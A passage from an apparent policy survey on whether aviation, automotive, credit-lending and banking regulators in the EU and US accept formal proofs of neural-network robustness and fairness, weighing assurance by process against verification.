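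Other properties in the standard concern how strongly the output reacts to a change, which inputs matter most to an answer, and which states a system can reach. The standard also describes the main types of method, such as solvers and bounds computed layer by layer, and where they fit into a network's development. It does not set a value for ε, so one company could follow it and prove robustness to changes of one brightness level, while another proves robustness to changes of eight. A customer would still have to ask what domain a proof covers. No law in this survey requires companies to use the standard.

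ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It extends two older standards to trained components and their data. One deals with faults in electronics and software, and the other with systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera that cannot detect a pedestrian in fog. A carmaker has to derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training data suit those requirements, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It then has to keep checking the argument against what happens on the road. A robustness proof can be part of the evidence, alongside tests and simulations.

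### Why aviation has gone furthest

Aviation accepted proofs about ordinary software long before neural networks became a concern. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, requires developers to trace every requirement to the code and test it, including with abnormal inputs. Since 2011, a supplement, DO-333, has set out how a proof can meet some of these objectives instead. Airbus had replaced some tests of A380 software with proofs even before then. In slides for engineers, Collins Aerospace (2019), a large maker of aircraft electronics, said that formal methods could eliminate "some, but not all" testing.

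Testing alone also cannot practically demonstrate the safety levels that aviation requires. A failure that would destroy a large aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence would require a thousand aircraft to fly continuously for 342 years. For software, regulators require a stricter development process when the consequences of a failure are worse, rather than a numerical failure rate.

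A trained network does not fit this process, because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Regulators therefore need new kinds of evidence, and they have to decide in advance what to accept, because an aircraft cannot carry passengers until an authority has approved its design. The networks that manufacturers first proposed were small and took inputs such as distances and speeds, which made them far easier to verify than networks that process camera images.

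In a project called ForMuLA, which ended in April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates how much longer an aircraft's mechanical bearings will last. They used proofs and supporting statistics to examine the quality of the data and whether the network was robust and behaved as intended. EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet several of its main objectives for certifying machine learning, but that the tools must first scale better. The project's report doesn't recommend a particular tool.

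Collins Aerospace goes a little further in its 2023 slides, calling formal methods an "anticipated means of compliance" for these objectives. The company is describing its own success, and the test was low-stakes because the bearing estimates are used by maintenance staff on the ground, not to steer an aircraft.

EASA took up the results in MLEAP, a research project with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis. EASA reports that the project's three test cases were ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control, and camera inspection of parts.

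In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as aviation's response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications set out a general framework. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to write it into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA also published a draft third edition of its technical guidance, open for comment until 12 August 2026. The draft extends the guidance to "advanced automation", in which a human may be absent during the operation (EASA, 2026).

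The aviation industry's own standard for machine learning on aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, was still in development this year (Kirov, 2026, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*). So even in aviation, companies do not yet have a finished process for using a proof about a neural network to get it approved.

American aviation regulators have preferred to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. In a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues from GE apply a method called Overarching Properties to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. A developer using this method argues that the specification captures what people want, that the system meets it, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. A verifier could help show that the system meets the specification, but not that the specification is the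 right one.

### Equal credit law in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex, but otherwise lets them consider any information they obtain (FDIC, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, applies the Act through rules called Regulation B.

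For decades Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law unintentionally if a neutral practice disproportionately harmed one group and the lender could not justify it. In the earlier example, the lender that favoured applicants from the north of the city would have had to show that its bonus met a legitimate business need and that no less unequal rule could meet that need as well.

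On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed this test and stated that the Act does not recognise liability for unequal effects, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect on 21 July. The bureau had already stopped using evidence of unequal effects and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also deleted references to unequal effects from its guidance and postponed fair lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

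The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May. They argue that the Act itself allows claims based on unequal effects, so the bureau had no power to abolish them. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair lending analysis to lenders and so have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the written arguments to continue until 12 January 2027 and the case to eventually reach the Supreme Court.

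Federal credit rules have thus moved from group fairness towards individual fairness, but this gives lenders little reason to use a verifier, because a model that never receives an applicant's race passes the matched-pair check automatically. The rule has also removed a reason to test such a model for proxies. A lender that deliberately chose a proxy to exclude a group would still break the law, but the evidence would be in its emails and meeting notes.

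Group rates still matter under other laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages, allows claims of unequal effect. States can also apply their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest.

The treatment of age shows how far the law can differ from the property that researchers check. Regulation B allows a statistically sound credit scoring system to use age, provided that it does not count an age of 62 or more against the applicant. Written as a specification, with s as the score and x as the rest of the application, this becomes roughly:

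for every x, every age a ≥ 62 and every adult age b < 62, s(x, a) ≥ s(x, b).

A model may lawfully score a 50-year-old higher than a 25-year-old with the same finances, so the usual matched-pair check on age would reject some lawful models. A verifier could just as easily run a version of the check that matches the law. For a system to be "statistically sound" in the legal sense, the lender must derive it from data on real applicants by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. A proof about the network cannot replace those data.

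### Reasons for refusal

Lenders must also tell refused applicants why, or tell them that they can ask. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must be specific and must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The lender does not have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

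The commentary allows several ways of choosing the main reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed, and another compares them with the average among all applicants. These two methods can give different reasons, as in this invented case.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
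|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 5 | 66 | 26 |
| Existing debts | 30 | 50 | 20 | 52 | 22 |
| Length of credit record | 20 | 22 | 2 | 27 | 7 |

The first method makes existing debts the main reason, and the second makes it payment history. Both are lawful.

A neural network is harder to explain because it does not score each input separately. The small credit network that compares two incomes refuses an applicant who declares $71,000 and can document $39,000. Lowering the declared income by $3,000 would reverse the decision, as would raising the documented income by the same amount. The reason for the refusal is the gap between the two incomes, which does not appear on the application form. In a network with hundreds of inputs, the reason may be a combination of inputs that has no name.

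The CFPB told lenders in a 2022 circular that the complexity of an algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons for refusing credit. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also withdrew a second circular on reasons for refusal, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). Lenders must still give accurate reasons. This duty applies to each decision separately, so a lender can meet it by examining the model's behaviour on that application, without a proof that covers all applicants.

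### Bank guidance on models

Banks also answer to supervisors for the quality of their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes testing models before use, comparing their predictions with real outcomes, and monitoring for changes in the market or the customers. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force a change.

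The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and leaves out generative AI, so it does not cover the language models in Bowen and colleagues' loan experiments. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 OCC document on examining credit scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

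Model risk here means the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A model that predicts default well but treats two matched applicants differently may pose little risk of this kind, apart from the cost of a lawsuit. A bank could still use a proof as evidence that a model's design is sound, for instance by showing its reviewers that more on-time payments never lower a score. The agencies are open to different kinds of evidence, and note that for some models, comparing results with another model may be more practical than evaluating the theory.

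### Cars in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA sets standards for parts such as brakes and airbags, but no federal standard specifies how well driving software must recognise a pedestrian or stay out of a closed lane. The agency does not approve a robotaxi's software before the car goes on the road. Companies must report certain crashes, and they must recall vehicles to fix any defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety.

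The law therefore has no requirement that corresponds to robustness or fairness. The maker's own certificate is enough to put a vehicle on sale, and after that the evidence that matters is whether defects appear. A company also does not have to prove that its remedy removes a defect, as Waymo's repeated recalls over closed lanes show. States can add their own conditions, as California did with its freeway ban.

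### The case for assurance by process

Many safety engineers and regulators defend this reliance on testing, audits, human review and recalls. They argue that a network is only one part of a system that includes other software and the people who act on its outputs. An audit can examine the whole system. At Waymo, for example, it could cover the remote assistants as well as the image recognition.

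A recall also works for faults that nobody foresaw. A regulator who sees cars driving into closed lanes can act without first defining a closed lane mathematically. A legal minimum for certified robustness would instead make companies optimise a number that may have little to do with crashes, and it might make cars worse at reading ordinary signs.

Process requirements can be proportionate. The American banking agencies want the rigour of a review to match a model's complexity and importance, so a small lender with a simple scorecard does not need the same review process as a large bank. Supporters of process requirements can also point to passenger aircraft, whose software has an excellent record and is checked mostly through reviews and tests.

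These are strong arguments against making proof a general legal requirement, particularly for camera networks, but they are weaker arguments for relying on process alone. A requirement for "appropriate" robustness means little until someone specifies how much is appropriate, and a network can be faulty even when its file of test reports is complete. A recall also comes only after the public has been exposed to the fault. Process works in aviation partly because an independent authority examines the evidence before an aircraft carries passengers, which does not happen with American robotaxis or most credit models.

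### What verification researchers answer

Verification researchers reply that a process is only as good as its checks. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, even though an auditor reading the papers on them would, in most cases, have found the right steps in the right order.

Regulators certify safety-critical systems without formal guarantees, so when Ladner and colleagues write that such guarantees are "essential for certification and reliability", they are wrong if this is meant to describe current law. The statement is better read as a claim about what certifiers ought to require. In the same introduction, they admit that verifying neural networks "remains an open problem", and a regulator can hardly make approval depend on a proof that the best tools often fail to find.

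A more modest approach is to use proofs within the process. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* describes work at Collins Aerospace on mathematically bounding a network's error on unseen inputs, where engineers would usually rely on a statistical estimate with a confidence level. Grese and Pasareanu's *Verification of the learned model*, in the University of York's guidance for safety engineers, suggests two further uses.

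The first is to prove only that the worst mistake cannot happen. Their example is a network in a partly automated car that classifies the driver's reactions as slow, medium or fast. Around an input x with the answer "fast", the property is

for every x′ within ε of x, L(x′) ≠ "slow".

This property is easier to prove than local robustness because the network can switch between "fast" and "medium" and still pass. It also suits certifiers, who care more about dangerous errors than harmless ones. A carmaker could similarly prove that small changes to the input never make the network read a stop sign as a speed limit, while allowing it to confuse a stop sign with a give-way sign.

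They also suggest using proofs while the system is running. Engineers group similar training examples that share a label and verify a region around the centre of each group. The car then checks whether a new input lies inside one of these regions. If it does not, a safety controller can treat the network's answer with more caution. This gives a certificate a practical use that an auditor can inspect. For a camera network, however, the regions that verifiers can now prove are so small that few images from the road would fall inside one, and the controller would be cautious nearly all the time. The scheme is much more promising for a network with only a few inputs.
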